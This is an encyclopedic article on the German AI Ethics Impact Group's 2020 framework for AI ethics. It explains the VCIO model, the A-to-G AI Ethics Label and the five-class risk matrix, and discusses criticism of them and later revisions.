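# The AI Ethics Impact Group and its proposed AI ethics label

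## The group, its members and the 2020 report

The AI Ethics Impact Group (AIEI Group) is a German consortium of computer scientists, engineers, philosophers and social scientists. It formed in 2019 under the leadership of the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a policy foundation. On 2 April 2020 the group published *From Principles to Practice*, in which 17 authors proposed a way to check how far an AI system lives up to ethical values and a way to decide how strict that check should be.

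The proposal has three parts. The VCIO model breaks an ethical value down into things an assessor can look up or observe. The AI Ethics Label, modelled on the European Union's energy label for household appliances, rates an AI system from A to G on each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The risk matrix sorts uses of AI into five classes by the harm a system could do and how dependent people are on its decision.

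VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern that should guide action, such as transparency. A criterion is a condition that defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. An indicator is a question whose answer shows whether the system meets the criterion. An observable is one of the possible answers to that question, which are ranked from best to worst.

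The 2020 report uses "AI" to mean algorithmic decision-making systems, which are technical systems that wholly or partly automate decisions, whether they learn from data or follow rules written by people.

### Many guidelines, few ways to check them

The group's starting point was the large number of existing AI ethics guidelines. By early 2020 companies, governments and associations had issued well over a hundred sets, most of them naming similar values. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had examined 84 such documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all of them. The documents also interpreted the same principle differently. Under transparency, some called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of the system's limitations,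 the data it used or its funding.

Enforcement mechanisms were rarer still. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), published a few weeks after the AIEI Group's report, reviewed more than 160 guidelines collected by the organisation AlgorithmWatch and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Haas and Gießler wondered whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none.

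The AIEI Group described how vague principles cause problems for companies, oversight bodies and lawmakers. Companies that develop AI do not know what the principles require of them and fear new red tape. Oversight bodies and watchdog organisations cannot measure whether anyone has followed them. Lawmakers do not know how to write rules that protect citizens without holding back innovation. At least one member, Hagendorff, had already studied this literature. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared the guidelines and asked how far research and development followed them.

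### The eight partners

VDE brought experience in setting standards. It had about 36,000 members in 2020, combines science, standards work and product testing, and represents Germany in the international and European standards bodies for electrical engineering and telecommunications. According to *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, an account by HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre that took part, VDE organised the group to begin work on a standardised way of evaluating AI applications. The timing was favourable, since work on a national standards roadmap for AI began in October 2019, according to the German standards institute, DIN (2019). Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, who led the AIEI Group's project, spoke at the launch about roadmaps for AI and for AI ethics.

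The Bertelsmann Stiftung had worked on the social effects of algorithms for several years and had its own set of principles, which it wanted to see used. The other six partners were research institutes and a think tank.

| Institution | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| VDE | Led the project through Hallensleben; knowledge of standards and testing |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | Led jointly with VDE, through Carla Hustedt; experience from its Ethics of Algorithms project |
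| Technical University of Darmstadt | Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology, supplied the basis of the VCIO model |
| High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) | Andreas Kaminski's philosophy department worked on the VCIO model |
| Algorithm Accountability Lab, Technical University of Kaiserslautern | The risk matrix |
| iRights.Lab, a think tank | Helped apply the VCIO model to particular values |
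| International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities, Tübingen | Findings from research projects on value-oriented AI development |
| Institute of Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, Karlsruhe | Experience in advising politics and industry on the handling of technology |

Two of the main components were older than the group. Hubig had set out his approach to indicators in a 2016 paper. The risk matrix came from a regulatory proposal that Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig of the Kaiserslautern laboratory had written for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations in 2019. Krafft, but not Zweig, was among the 2020 report's 17 authors. The group connected the two components, made a first attempt at filling in the VCIO model for AI, and added the label. None of the eight partners was a vendor of AI systems, so the companies that would have to earn the grades had not yet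 been involved as members.

Little is documented about how the 17 worked together. The University of Tübingen's *From principles to practice* (2020), a news item from the day of publication, dates the work of the university's three members from October 2019, about six months before publication. The group called its method science-based, interdisciplinary and participatory, but the partners did not describe in their own accounts how often the members met or how they settled disagreements. Hallensleben told HLRS that the group had timed its conclusion to coincide with the consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, and that he and his colleagues had been talking to the Commission's AI staff for several months.

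That deadline may be one reason the report is less finished than its design suggests. It contains worked examples for three of the six values, and it warns that even these are neither complete nor detailed enough for direct use.

### Ethics of Algorithms and the Algo.Rules

The foundation had started its Ethics of Algorithms project in 2017. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021) said the project aimed to make the debate about algorithms more factual and to bring the common good into it. It produced a representative survey of what Germans know and think about algorithms, studies of predictive policing, personnel management and health apps, and a report on more than 100 cases of automated decision-making in 16 European countries.

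It also produced guidelines, which DWIH New York's *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, a profile of the foundation, traces to a plan for an ethics code for programmers, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. The planners dropped the restriction to programmers because many other people shape what a system does, including the executives who set its goals, the people who collect the data and those who interpret the output.

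The result was the Algo.Rules, which the foundation developed with iRights.Lab. They began with an expert workshop in May 2018. That July, *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde, 2018) analysed the strengths and weaknesses of existing sets of principles. Forty experts gave feedback over the summer, and the public could comment on the draft online at the end of the year. The foundation published the *Algo.Rules* (2019) on 7 March 2019, and by mid-2020 it counted almost 500 participants in the process.

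The nine rules address everyone with a significant influence on a system. These people should understand how it works, assign responsibility for it, document its goals and expected impact, and test its security. They should tell people that they are dealing with an algorithm, keep the system intelligible and under human control, review its effects, and give those affected a way to complain. The rules concern procedure, and the drafters deliberately left out moral norms, which they thought made the rules usable to some degree in different cultures.

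The AIEI Group called the findings from the Algo.Rules essential to its framework, and parts of the 2020 report clearly draw on them. Under the intelligibility rule in Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, people should check whether a less complex system could reach the same objective without a significant loss of quality. The 2020 report turns this check into a transparency indicator and adds graded answers: given efficiency and accuracy, have the developers used the simplest and most intelligible model? The Algo.Rules and the risk matrix also share the principle that scrutiny should grow with a system's influence on people's lives. The group departed from the Algo.Rules on moral norms by putting justice and five other values at the top of its scheme, and it then had to define them.

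The rules' drafters had already noticed that many earlier catalogues failed because their makers neglected implementation, or because their plans for it came to nothing. A year later the foundation admitted that its own rules had the same problem. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *From principles to practice*, an article introducing the report, explains that people understand words like transparency and justice in many different ways, so developers are unsure what to do and supervisors have nothing definite to supervise. The foundation concluded that general principles first had to become measurable. It added that nobody had yet tested the label, the VCIO model or the risk matrix in practice.

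The Algo.Rules continued alongside the new framework. In June 2020, the Bertelsmann Stiftung published the *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, a guide for developers. It mentions the consortium's criteria and indicators and takes its questions about harm and dependence from Krafft and Zweig. A handbook for public administration followed in December.

### After 2020

In September 2022 the foundation replaced Ethics of Algorithms with a new project called reframe[Tech]. Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic announced the change in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Technology must be aligned with the common good* (2022). Fetic was also one of the 2020 report's 17 authors. They wrote that algorithmic risks were still often disregarded in practice, and that society needed binding efforts as well as a discussion of ethics. They listed the label among the earlier tools the new team would draw on, but the first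 governance instrument they planned to promote was a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use. The foundation has since revised the project's strategy again, in response to the rapid progress of AI and a debate that had come to focus on generative systems.

The AIEI Group seems never to have formally ended. Its members explained the framework in five videos and in talks, including one by Hauer and Hustedt (2020), in *AI Ethics*. VDE's *Politikbrief* (2021), a newsletter for politicians, still described the group in the present tense and recommended the label to the European Commission. A University of Stuttgart article that quotes Kaminski as a member of the group reported that the German ministries of justice and labour were working on a project to assess how the concept could be applied in employment and administration. VDE then published a specification based on the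 VCIO model with a new consortium in 2022. Researchers still credit the approach to the original group, as in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024).

### Three difficulties and the parts meant to meet them

The authors of 2020 thought that earlier proposals had failed to deal with three difficulties, and they built the framework around them.

The importance of each value depends on context. A system used in the courts needs more privacy and fairness than one that organises industrial production, and in medicine reliability may matter most. Values can also conflict, since a more transparent system may protect privacy less, and cultures rank them differently. The group therefore used the VCIO model to describe and rate the system itself, and a separate risk matrix to classify its use. The rating stays the same wherever the system is used. The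 group left regulators and users to decide whether a system is acceptable, so neither the rating nor the label includes that judgement. Kaminski later told the University of Stuttgart that the concept always evaluates an application in its specific context. This is true of the framework as a whole, but the letters on the label do not change with context.

The effects of AI also depend on the organisation that uses it. The goals behind a system and the people who work with its output matter as much as its data and code. In the case of transparency, a developer can make a model explainable, but a person refused a loan learns nothing from this unless the bank passes the explanation on. The VCIO model therefore contains requirements for the technical system, which developers are responsible for, and requirements for its introduction and use, which the organisation running it is responsible for.

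The people who would use an ethics framework need different things from it. Vendors want something easy to implement. Developers are trained more for technical problems than for ethical dilemmas, so they need straightforward guidance. Purchasers want to compare offers, and citizens want to understand at a glance how good the systems affecting their lives are. The label is the part of the framework meant for all of them, because it condenses the assessment into a few letters without reducing it to a single pass or fail. Whether one graphic can serve such different readers is an empirical question, and the group's evidence in 2020 was the success of labels in other industries.

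### Requirements on the system and on the process

The group needed to justify examining both the system and the process around it, because some people in AI ethics favour one approach and some the other. Requirements on the system are easier to verify, and they make products comparable. Requirements on the process, such as consulting the people affected before design begins, work better when people disagree about what a value demands.

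The AIEI Group was wary of relying on process alone. It feared "fig leaf behaviour" by vendors, especially large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, which could follow every prescribed step and change little. Process rules also tend to move decisions of public importance into internal committees that outsiders cannot observe, and they depend on good intentions, which a regulator cannot take for granted. Kaminski likewise told HLRS that he expected advisory boards inside companies to become pro forma and ineffective.

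He was no more hopeful about the opposite approach of writing ethical rules into the algorithm itself. He argued that no set of rules would win international agreement for every application, and that much of what people do relies on unwritten rules. He gave the example of merging into heavy traffic. The highway code does not cover how to do this, and a driver who follows it strictly may wait a long time.

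So the group put both kinds of requirement into the same list. For transparency, the questions include whether people can inspect the model well enough to discover its weaknesses and whether the developers worked out their explanations with the people who will need them. This makes it harder for a company to merely appear ethical, but a skilled compliance department can write good answers to questions about participation and documentation too, so much depends on who checks them. The group offered only an "initial hypothesis" about this, in a footnote, that the better grades would need independent assessment and manufacturers would assess themselves for the rest.

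## The VCIO model: from values to checkable answers

An assessor would get their questions from the VCIO model. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted the model to define what a value means, show how to check whether a system fulfils it, and help people deal with conflicts between values. Most people agree, for example, that algorithms should not discriminate, but they disagree about what counts as discrimination and how to detect it.

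### One branch of the transparency table

Transparency is at the top of this branch. The group defined it as the explainability and interpretability of a system, including its model and its data. People should be able to understand how the system works in general and how it reached a particular output, and the explanation has to suit whoever needs it.

Criteria make a value more specific. The transparency table has three criteria: disclosure of where the data sets came from, disclosure of the properties of the algorithm or model, and accessibility. An assessor usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so the model also needs indicators and observables.

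| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | "Is the data's origin documented?" |
| Best observable | Yes, with full logs of the training and operating data and a record of each version of the data sets |
| Middle observable | Yes, but an intermediary such as the data supplier keeps the logs and the record of versions |
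| Worst observable | No, nobody logs, controls or documents the data |

The assessor works through this table from bottom to top. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system whose developer got the training data from a broker, and only the broker keeps logs. The middle answer applies, so the system partly meets the criterion and is moderately transparent on this question. The label then needs a rule for combining this answer with those to the other eleven transparency questions.

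The number of possible answers varies by question. "Who has access to information about data sets and the algorithm/model used?" has four, from most to least open: everyone, the people directly affected, only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, and nobody.

A criterion usually needs several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria. The answers about data logging appear again, almost unchanged, in the accountability table, but there they follow a question about logging the design process. This looks like a mistake, since a developer can log every data set without recording why the team designed the system as it did.

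### Why each level needs negotiation

According to the group, nobody can deduce the lower rows of the table from the upper ones. At every level people have to make a new value judgement, using scientific and technical knowledge, and defend it to others.

The transparency table contains several such judgements. The group ranked a developer's own logs above those of an intermediary, but someone else might trust an independent intermediary more. Another indicator is whether people have tested and used the model before, and the worst answer is that the model is new. A critic could argue that a new model with complete documentation is fully transparent, and that this indicator belongs under reliability.

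The idea comes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who called it "indicator politics" in his 2016 paper. The group illustrated it with his example of a lake. Everyone around the lake may want it to be sustainable and agree that this requires good water quality. But people who drink from the lake judge quality by whether the water is fit to drink, while people who fish there judge it by whether the water supports the fish's food chain. The phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, but a low level is better for drinking water than for fish. Even an exact phosphate measurement therefore doesn't settle whether the water is good. How the answers are ranked depends on the criterion, and the choice of criterion depends on whose use of the lake matters more.

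An AI system can raise the same problem. Under transparency, the best answer to the question of who can access the information is "everyone." But if the information reveals something about the people in the data, someone assessing privacy might rank the answers in the opposite order.

Hubig (2007) had developed this view of values earlier in *Die Kunst des Möglichen II*, a book on the ethics of technology. He described values as implicit rules that people accept for justifying their preferences, means and goals. People can accept the same rule and still disagree about how to apply it, as in a legal dispute over phosphate substitutes between the companies Henkel and Rhône-Poulenc. Even people who agree that environmental quality means keeping materials in a cycle can disagree about which cycle is better. One option is to keep using phosphates and remove them in expensive treatment plants,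 and the other is to use biodegradable substitutes that settle in river sand.

People can also agree on a value and its meaning but disagree about the consequences of an action. Germany's environment agency and environmental groups both wanted to save the rainforests. The agency expected a boycott of tropical timber to lower prices and speed up felling, while the groups expected it to protect the forests.

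Hubig concluded that people who assess technology adjust their values in practice, instead of working down from fixed ones. They compare their values with the consequences of applying them, and revise one or the other until they can accept both. The philosopher John Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. On this view, an unacceptable result at the bottom of a VCIO table could be a reason to redefine the value at the top.

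The group proposed that European standards committees bring experts and stakeholders together to refine the tables. It did not explain what should happen if they failed to agree.

### When values conflict

The group accepted that when a system can fulfil one value only by violating another, measurement cannot resolve the conflict and someone has to rank the values. A regulator can do this for a particular kind of use, for example by negotiating with everyone affected. Users can also rank values by their own preferences, and may ask for more than the regulator's minimum. Kaminski told the University of Stuttgart that societies with different values could use the concept because nobody has to fix the values in absolute terms.

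The group offered two strategies for ranking values. The bottom-up strategy starts with the most urgent problem, meaning the one that would make further action difficult if left unsolved. The group compared this to Aristotle's account of equity, which concerns when it is right to depart from a value in a particular case. The top-down strategy gives priority to option values and legacy values, which affect what people can do beyond the present situation. Hubig had taken both terms from economists' work on public goods and given them his own meanings.

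Option values concern future possibilities. A person who has never walked in a nearby forest still has the option of doing so, and loses it if someone fells the trees. Legacy values concern people's ability to make value judgements at all. For Hubig, protecting them means preserving the social structures in which people learn to judge, such as education and the experience of nature. He gave the example of the Lac de Sainte-Croix, a reservoir whose builders flooded a small town but kept its inhabitants together by rebuilding it with the same structure on the new shore. He excluded traditions of dogmatic upbringing and oppression from protection because they undermine people's autonomy.

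Suppose a hospital could make a diagnostic system more reliable by giving its developer more patient records. Option values would count against this if patients could never get their data back. Legacy values would count against it if doctors relied on the system so much that they could no longer judge its decisions or their own.

The two kinds of value can also conflict. Hubig gave priority to legacy values, because respecting them does not prevent new options from developing, while creating new options can destroy the structures that legacy values protect. He admitted that this only pointed towards a solution, since people also disagree about what has option or legacy value. The 2020 report leaves the hardest cases to these two kinds of value, which are even more abstract than transparency or privacy. It omits Hubig's priority rule and gives no criteria, indicators or observables for either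 kind.

The tables include two questions about handling conflicts. One is whether there is an authority to settle disputes over transparency. The other, under justice, is whether anyone has identified and assessed trade-offs, and the best answer is a regular external assessment of the technology's impact. The answers can show that someone dealt with a conflict, but not whether the decision was good.

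### The content of the six values

The group chose its six values after a meta-analysis of the literature. It regarded them as basic requirements for preventing harm and for developing AI in the public interest. Only three of the values have tables, which the group called "a suggestion and work-in-progress".

| Value | What it covers | How far the group developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Understanding the model, the data and individual outputs | 3 criteria, 12 indicators |
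| Accountability | Naming who is responsible in advance, and providing compensation afterwards even if nobody is clearly at fault | 5 criteria, 14 indicators |
| Justice | Non-discrimination, participation and the working conditions of people who label data | 5 criteria, 18 indicators |
| Privacy | Limits on the use of personal data, consent, deletion and anonymisation | Prose only |
| Reliability | Working as intended, tolerating errors and resisting attacks | Prose only |
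| Environmental sustainability | Energy use, discarded hardware and benefits to the environment | Prose only |

The prose contains material for indicators. Under privacy, for example, the group discussed whether supposedly anonymous data could still identify people, and under sustainability it called for information on power consumption. An assessor would still have to write the questions and rank the answers. Sustainability is also difficult to fit into a rating that should not depend on context. The group suggested giving systems credit for environmental benefits, such as detecting illegal fishing or bush fires in satellite images, but these benefits depend on what people use the system for.

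Justice has the longest table because the group wanted it to cover more than fairness in a system's outputs. Machine learning depends on people who label large data sets by hand, often for specialised companies in Asia that deny them a minimum wage or other workers' rights. One indicator is therefore whether anyone has evaluated working conditions such as those in data labelling. The best answer is an external evaluation, followed by an internal one and then none. Under this wording, a company could get the best answer even if the external evaluation found terrible conditions.

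Other indicators measure participation by whether affected groups can take part regularly, only once or not at all, and by whether anyone can request a check for bias or only people who have first proved that the system affected them personally.

The justice table also covers statistical fairness, where the best answer can be impossible to achieve. For bias in training data, that answer requires demographic parity as well as equality of odds and opportunities. A lender achieves demographic parity if it approves the same share of applicants in every group. It achieves equality of odds if, in every group, it approves the same share *t* of the applicants who would repay and the same share *f* of those who would default. If a share *p* of a group would repay, the lender approves *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of that group. When *p* differs between two groups, their approval rates can be equal only if *t*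 = *f*, meaning the lender is no more likely to approve applicants who would repay than those who would default. A useful system cannot then satisfy both conditions, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

### Adding principles: the VPCIO model

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, found the VCIO model practical and easy to understand but argued that it lacks a level. They pointed out that the 2020 report, *From Principles to Practice*, did not state any principles. All three work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Hillerbrand co-wrote the 2020 report.

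They distinguish values, which describe what is good, from principles, which describe what it is right to do. Well-being, for example, is a desirable state, but a developer cannot tell from the word alone how to act. They therefore added principles between values and criteria and called the result VPCIO. The new level also makes it easier to connect the model to published AI ethics guidelines, which consist largely of principles, many of which they share.

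Their version has three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability become principles. One principle under well-being is to enhance autonomy, and one of its criteria is that the system improves human decision-making. One indicator for this criterion is whether the system encourages users to make decisions. To get the best answer, a system that suggests options to an operator must supply all the relevant information, avoid steering them towards any option, and make it just as easy to choose something else.

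The criticism of the group's wording is fair, since the 2020 report uses "values" and "principles" loosely, but the need for another level is less clear. The group defined values as things that should guide action, and a developer who reads "disclosure of origin of data sets" already knows roughly what to do. Martin and colleagues also took many of their criteria from VDE's 2022 revision of the model, including those for accountability and most of those for transparency and privacy, so an assessor would ask many of the same questions under either scheme.

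Adding a principle can make the step from value to criterion easier to see and discuss, but people still have to agree on the principle. The principle of enhancing autonomy does not follow logically from the value of well-being, so Martin and colleagues had to defend the link with the example of a terminally ill person who may find peace in deciding to end life early. They based their values and principles on a near consensus among published guidelines, but Jobin and colleagues had already found that guidelines interpret the same principle in different ways.

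Martin and colleagues made a stronger case for adapting the indicators to each use. They developed their model around a robot that searches danger zones for radiological hazards so that emergency workers don't have to go in first. They then tried the model on a system that swaps faces in pictures for entertainment. The robot's operator needs training and information to avoid trusting it too much or too little, while a civilian it finds in the danger zone needs to know what it is for. The same question about transparency could therefore need different answers for different people.

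VDE's 2022 specification allows some indicators to be treated as so important that a G, the worst grade, on one of them fails the whole criterion. Martin and colleagues argued that for the robot's protection against attacks, even a D should count as a failure.

They then imagined that both systems discriminated. The face-swapping system produced worse pictures when one face belonged to a person of colour and the other to a white person. The robot detected people of colour 50 per cent of the time and other people 95 per cent of the time. Both systems failed a fairness criterion. For the face-swapping system, which was used for private entertainment, they thought it could be reasonable to let better results elsewhere offset the failure, as long as users learned of the low rating. For the robot, where someone's life could depend on being detected, they argued that the failure should determine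 the grade for justice as a whole.

These were thought experiments, and the detection rates do not come from tests of the real robot. The experiments show why the same failure can matter more in one use than in another, but not whether assessors could apply the adapted model consistently. The 2020 group's risk matrix already allowed for such differences. A regulator could use it to demand a better justice grade from a rescue robot than from an entertainment app without changing the indicators. Adapting the indicators could raise questions that a general list would miss, such as what a civilian in a danger zone needs to know. But a B for the robot would then not mean the same as a B for the face-swapping system, so purchasers would find it harder to compare products by their labels.

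## The A to G label and the risk matrix

The AI Ethics Impact Group designed the AI Ethics Label so that people could compare AI systems without reading the tables behind the grades. The label has one letter for each of the six values, and an A means that the system fulfils the value completely or almost completely. Because there is no overall grade, a vendor cannot use a good grade for reliability to hide a poor one for justice. A buyer who cares most about privacy can look at that letter alone.

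The group suggested five to seven levels, because fewer would hide real differences between systems and more would make the label hard to read at a glance. Turning the answers in the tables into letters is not straightforward, because most questions have fewer possible answers than the label has levels. For example, one question in the accountability table is whether responsibility for possible damage is documented, and the only answers are yes and no. A "no" could count as anything from B to G. Negotiators could give each answer a letter, or start with the letters and define what a system needs for each. The group expected either approach to take long negotiations with everyone involved.

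### Two ways to combine the answers

The label gives each value a single letter, so the group considered two rules for combining that value's many indicators. One rule averages them, as in school grades, where a D in one maths test and a B in another make a C. The other sets minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is.

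The group recommended the minimum-requirements rule because it considered every indicator necessary. For example, checking a system for bias doesn't help people if the developer does nothing about the results.

The same indicator grades can give a value very different overall grades, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose a value has three criteria. The first has four indicators, graded A, A, A and G, and the other two have only A's. In the strictest form of the minimum-requirements rule, the worst indicator sets the grade for the criterion and the worst criterion sets the grade for the value, so the value gets a G. Under the averaging rule, with A counted as 1 and G as 7, the first criterion scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 7) / 4 = 2.5, and the value scores (2.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.5, halfway between A and B.

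The strict result is reasonable if the G means that nobody recorded where the training data came from, but less so if it means only that the model is new, which is the lowest-rated answer to one of the transparency questions. The group's argument depends on every indicator being necessary, but some in its own tables are not.

The strict form also makes good grades harder to get for values with more indicators. If a system had an independent 90 per cent chance of an A on each indicator, it would have a 28 per cent chance of an A for transparency, which has 12 indicators, and a 15 per cent chance for justice, which has 18. An A for justice would often be impossible anyway, because its table requires kinds of equality that usually conflict.

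The group let negotiators set the minimum for each letter instead of committing to the strictest form. They could decide that a B allows one weak answer to a less important question. The group also mentioned that indicators can amplify or compensate for each other, or have a "killer" effect when a result crosses an agreed limit. It did not explain how compensation is consistent with its view that no indicator can replace another.

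The group conceded that its rule gives vendors little reason to improve beyond the minimum. If one weak answer keeps a value at B, better answers to the other questions do not change the letter. The group suggested adding a "+" when enough indicators are above the minimum, but did not say how many. The system in the example might then get a G+, which would show that most of its answers were good but could confuse shoppers.

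### Who awards the grades

The group tentatively suggested that grades A to D would need an independent assessment, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves. This would concentrate the checks on the grades that manufacturers have most reason to claim falsely. A manufacturer whose system deserved a G could still declare an E. The group did not say who the independent assessors would be or who would pay them.

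Research on a different AI label offers some evidence on whether people would trust such grades. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 people about a label that two of the researchers had helped to develop. The label rates AI models on power consumption, accuracy, speed and robustness, and combines these into an overall grade. It therefore touches on environmental sustainability and reliability, but not on the AI Ethics Impact Group's other four values.

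Eight of the interviewees had built basic machine-learning models, three were experts, four used AI services and one was a beginner. The interviewers showed them labels for two image-recognition models and then other sources of information, such as a research paper and a blog article. The first model had an overall A. The second was more accurate (81 per cent against 63) but had a C because it was slower and used more than twice as much energy. One interviewee asked how the label weighted accuracy against power. The AI Ethics Label has no overall grade, so it avoids weighting one value against another, but the weighting problem remains within each value.

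None of the interviewees strongly opposed labelling, and many liked being able to compare models quickly. They hardly mentioned energy use until they saw the labels, so what a label includes may affect what buyers care about. Some misunderstood the terms. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely hallucinates, when it referred to how well the model copes with altered images. If people working with AI can misread a technical term with a measurement beside it, consumers may have more trouble with a letter grade for justice.

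Many interviewees wanted a central, official and independent body to issue the labels, but they struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an issuer would be biased. One mentioned bribery, and another said companies had tricked the system for organic food labels. Interviewees also disagreed about self-certification. Some wanted an open system in which anyone could check a grade, while others did not want companies making up their own labels. The AI Ethics Impact Group's mix of independent assessment and self-declaration would probably not satisfy all of them.

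The study gives little evidence of how many people want AI labels. Fischer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media, which may have attracted people already interested in the idea, and five of the 16 participants were former colleagues of at least one researcher. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, a summary by two of the researchers, recommends a larger quantitative study that tests different designs in realistic situations. In earlier research on trust seals for AI, one study found positive effects and another found none.

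### Grading a system before anyone knows its use

The AI Ethics Impact Group claimed that assessors could grade a system before anyone used it. Its example was a system that predicts whether convicted criminals will reoffend. The system would have the same grades whether a court used it in parole hearings or a social service used it to plan support after release. Vendors could then have a product graded once, and buyers could compare products before choosing one.

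Several indicators in the accountability table concern the organisation operating the system: whether it has assigned responsibilities, has money or insurance to compensate people, has an ombudsperson, and lets staff discuss mistakes without excessive fear of punishment. A vendor cannot answer these questions before it has a customer. Two hospitals could also give different answers about the same product, and under the strict rule a single bad answer could turn an A into a G.

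The group responded that the emphasis can shift between the requirements for developers and those for the organisation using the system, depending on who is applying the framework and when. This works for an internal checklist, but on a label it would mean that a vendor's accountability grade and a hospital's measured different things. Separate labels for the product and its operation would be clearer, but the group did not propose them.

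Even the technical quality of a system can depend on who uses it. Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, described a test by the Canadian company Winterlight Labs for neurological diseases such as Alzheimer's. The company had trained the test's software on native English speakers with a particular dialect, some of whom had Alzheimer's and struggled to find words. The software learned to associate short pauses with the disease, so it wrongly flagged people who paused because they were less familiar with English or the dialect. A reliability grade based on the original speakers would have misled a clinic with many immigrant patients.

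Krafft and Zweig concluded that nobody can evaluate and approve these systems apart from their social context. They therefore rejected proposals for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an equivalent of the German bodies that inspect cars and machinery. A year later Krafft co-wrote the 2020 report, whose grades do not depend on context. The two positions are partly compatible, because the grades only describe a system, and approval requires separately examining its use. But the Alzheimer's test shows that a description can also be wrong for a new group of people. The grades would at least need to come with a statement of the conditions under which the assessors tested the system.

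### The two axes of the risk matrix

The group uses the risk matrix to examine how a system is used. Krafft and Zweig developed it in their 2019 proposal because they thought it wasteful to check clothing recommendations as strictly as medical systems. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (2022), Krafft, Zweig and König used a risk matrix to determine which ways of holding operators accountable suit different applications.

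The horizontal axis is the intensity of potential harm. It covers effects on fundamental rights, equality and social justice, the number of people affected, and effects on society as a whole. Effects on society are a separate item because harm to society can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. A false news story in a social media feed wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, but the mass spread of such stories can weaken trust in democracy.

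Some harms are also easy to miss. Krafft and Zweig cited a survey in which 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra for seats sat apart from their companions, compared with an average of 18 per cent across airlines. The safety risk, beyond the annoyance, became apparent when a Royal Aeronautical Society study found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the flow of people, and can delay everyone's escape.

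The group did not want assessors to simply multiply the amount of harm by its probability. That method could give the same score to a nuclear accident, which is unlikely but catastrophic, and to going out without an umbrella before a storm, which is likely to cause harm, but only a little.

The vertical axis is dependence on the decision, which has three factors:

- **Control** is whether a person decides what to do with the output. A shopper can ignore a recommended product, but an automatic emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station happens without anyone's approval.
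- **Switchability** is whether people can change to another system or avoid such systems altogether. This is difficult when the operator is a monopoly or a government.
- **Redress** is whether people can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time. Taxpayers in some German states cannot avoid automated tax assessment, but if they object, a human official reviews the result.

In 2019 this axis covered only the chance of getting a second assessment, from another system or a person. Hauer and Hustedt called it the individual's freedom of action. The 2020 report confusingly uses "vulnerability" for both axes, meaning potential harm in the charts and dependence in the text.

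The group illustrated the matrix with a single recommendation algorithm. A company could use the algorithm to choose clothing advertisements, search results, job advertisements, election advertisements, or the medicines and therapies a person can get. The technical components could be identical, but the risk rises from the first of these uses to the last.

### Five classes and their duties

Krafft and Zweig divided the matrix into five classes and gave examples for the first four. The duties are cumulative, so a system in class 3 also has to meet those of classes 1 and 2.

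| Class | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clothing advertisements | No rating and no permanent checks, but an investigation if someone suspects harm |
| 1 | Search results | Provide an interface for testing the system from outside, and explain its role in the decision |
| 2 | Job advertisements | Disclose the input data to an audience chosen by the regulator, and let authorities recalculate the system's quality scores |
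| 3 | Election advertisements | Open the training data and learning method to inspection, and use only systems whose decisions people can understand |
| 4 | Autonomous weapons | No AI system allowed |

The group expected most AI systems to fall into class 0. The duties in the higher classes went beyond what companies were doing in 2019. Krafft and Zweig found that Google published more than 150 pages on how it evaluates search results but said little about its learning method. They found no public information about the training data or quality scores of StepStone, a job platform they put in class 2.

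Class 3 is especially demanding. Krafft and Zweig accepted simple methods such as linear regression and small decision trees, but thought that the decisions of neural networks could not be explained given the state of research. Taken literally, this would exclude today's large language models from class 3. Access to the code would not be enough to meet the requirement. When France published its tax software in 2017, the code had about 17,000 variables and was written in its own language, and nobody outside could run it until hackathon participants built the missing compiler.

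The 2020 report changed the two highest classes. It added to class 3 any system that people do not know about or that works against their expectations. It also removed an exception from class 4. Krafft and Zweig would have allowed a class 4 system if its overall benefit was provably high enough, but the group wanted developers to reduce the harm or dependence until the use fitted class 3.

Choosing a class requires judgement. Krafft and Zweig put China's planned citizen score in the highest-risk corner, but expected the Chinese government to place it further left because it would see large benefits for society. They recommended workshops in which the main parties try to agree.

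A system's class can depend on how easily outsiders can study it, as well as on its use. Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine in class 1 because a 2017 project, to which more than 4,000 people donated their search results, had found almost no personalisation. Outsiders could hardly study Facebook's news feed in the same way, so they assumed greater possible harm and put it in class 2. This gives companies a reason to allow outside research.

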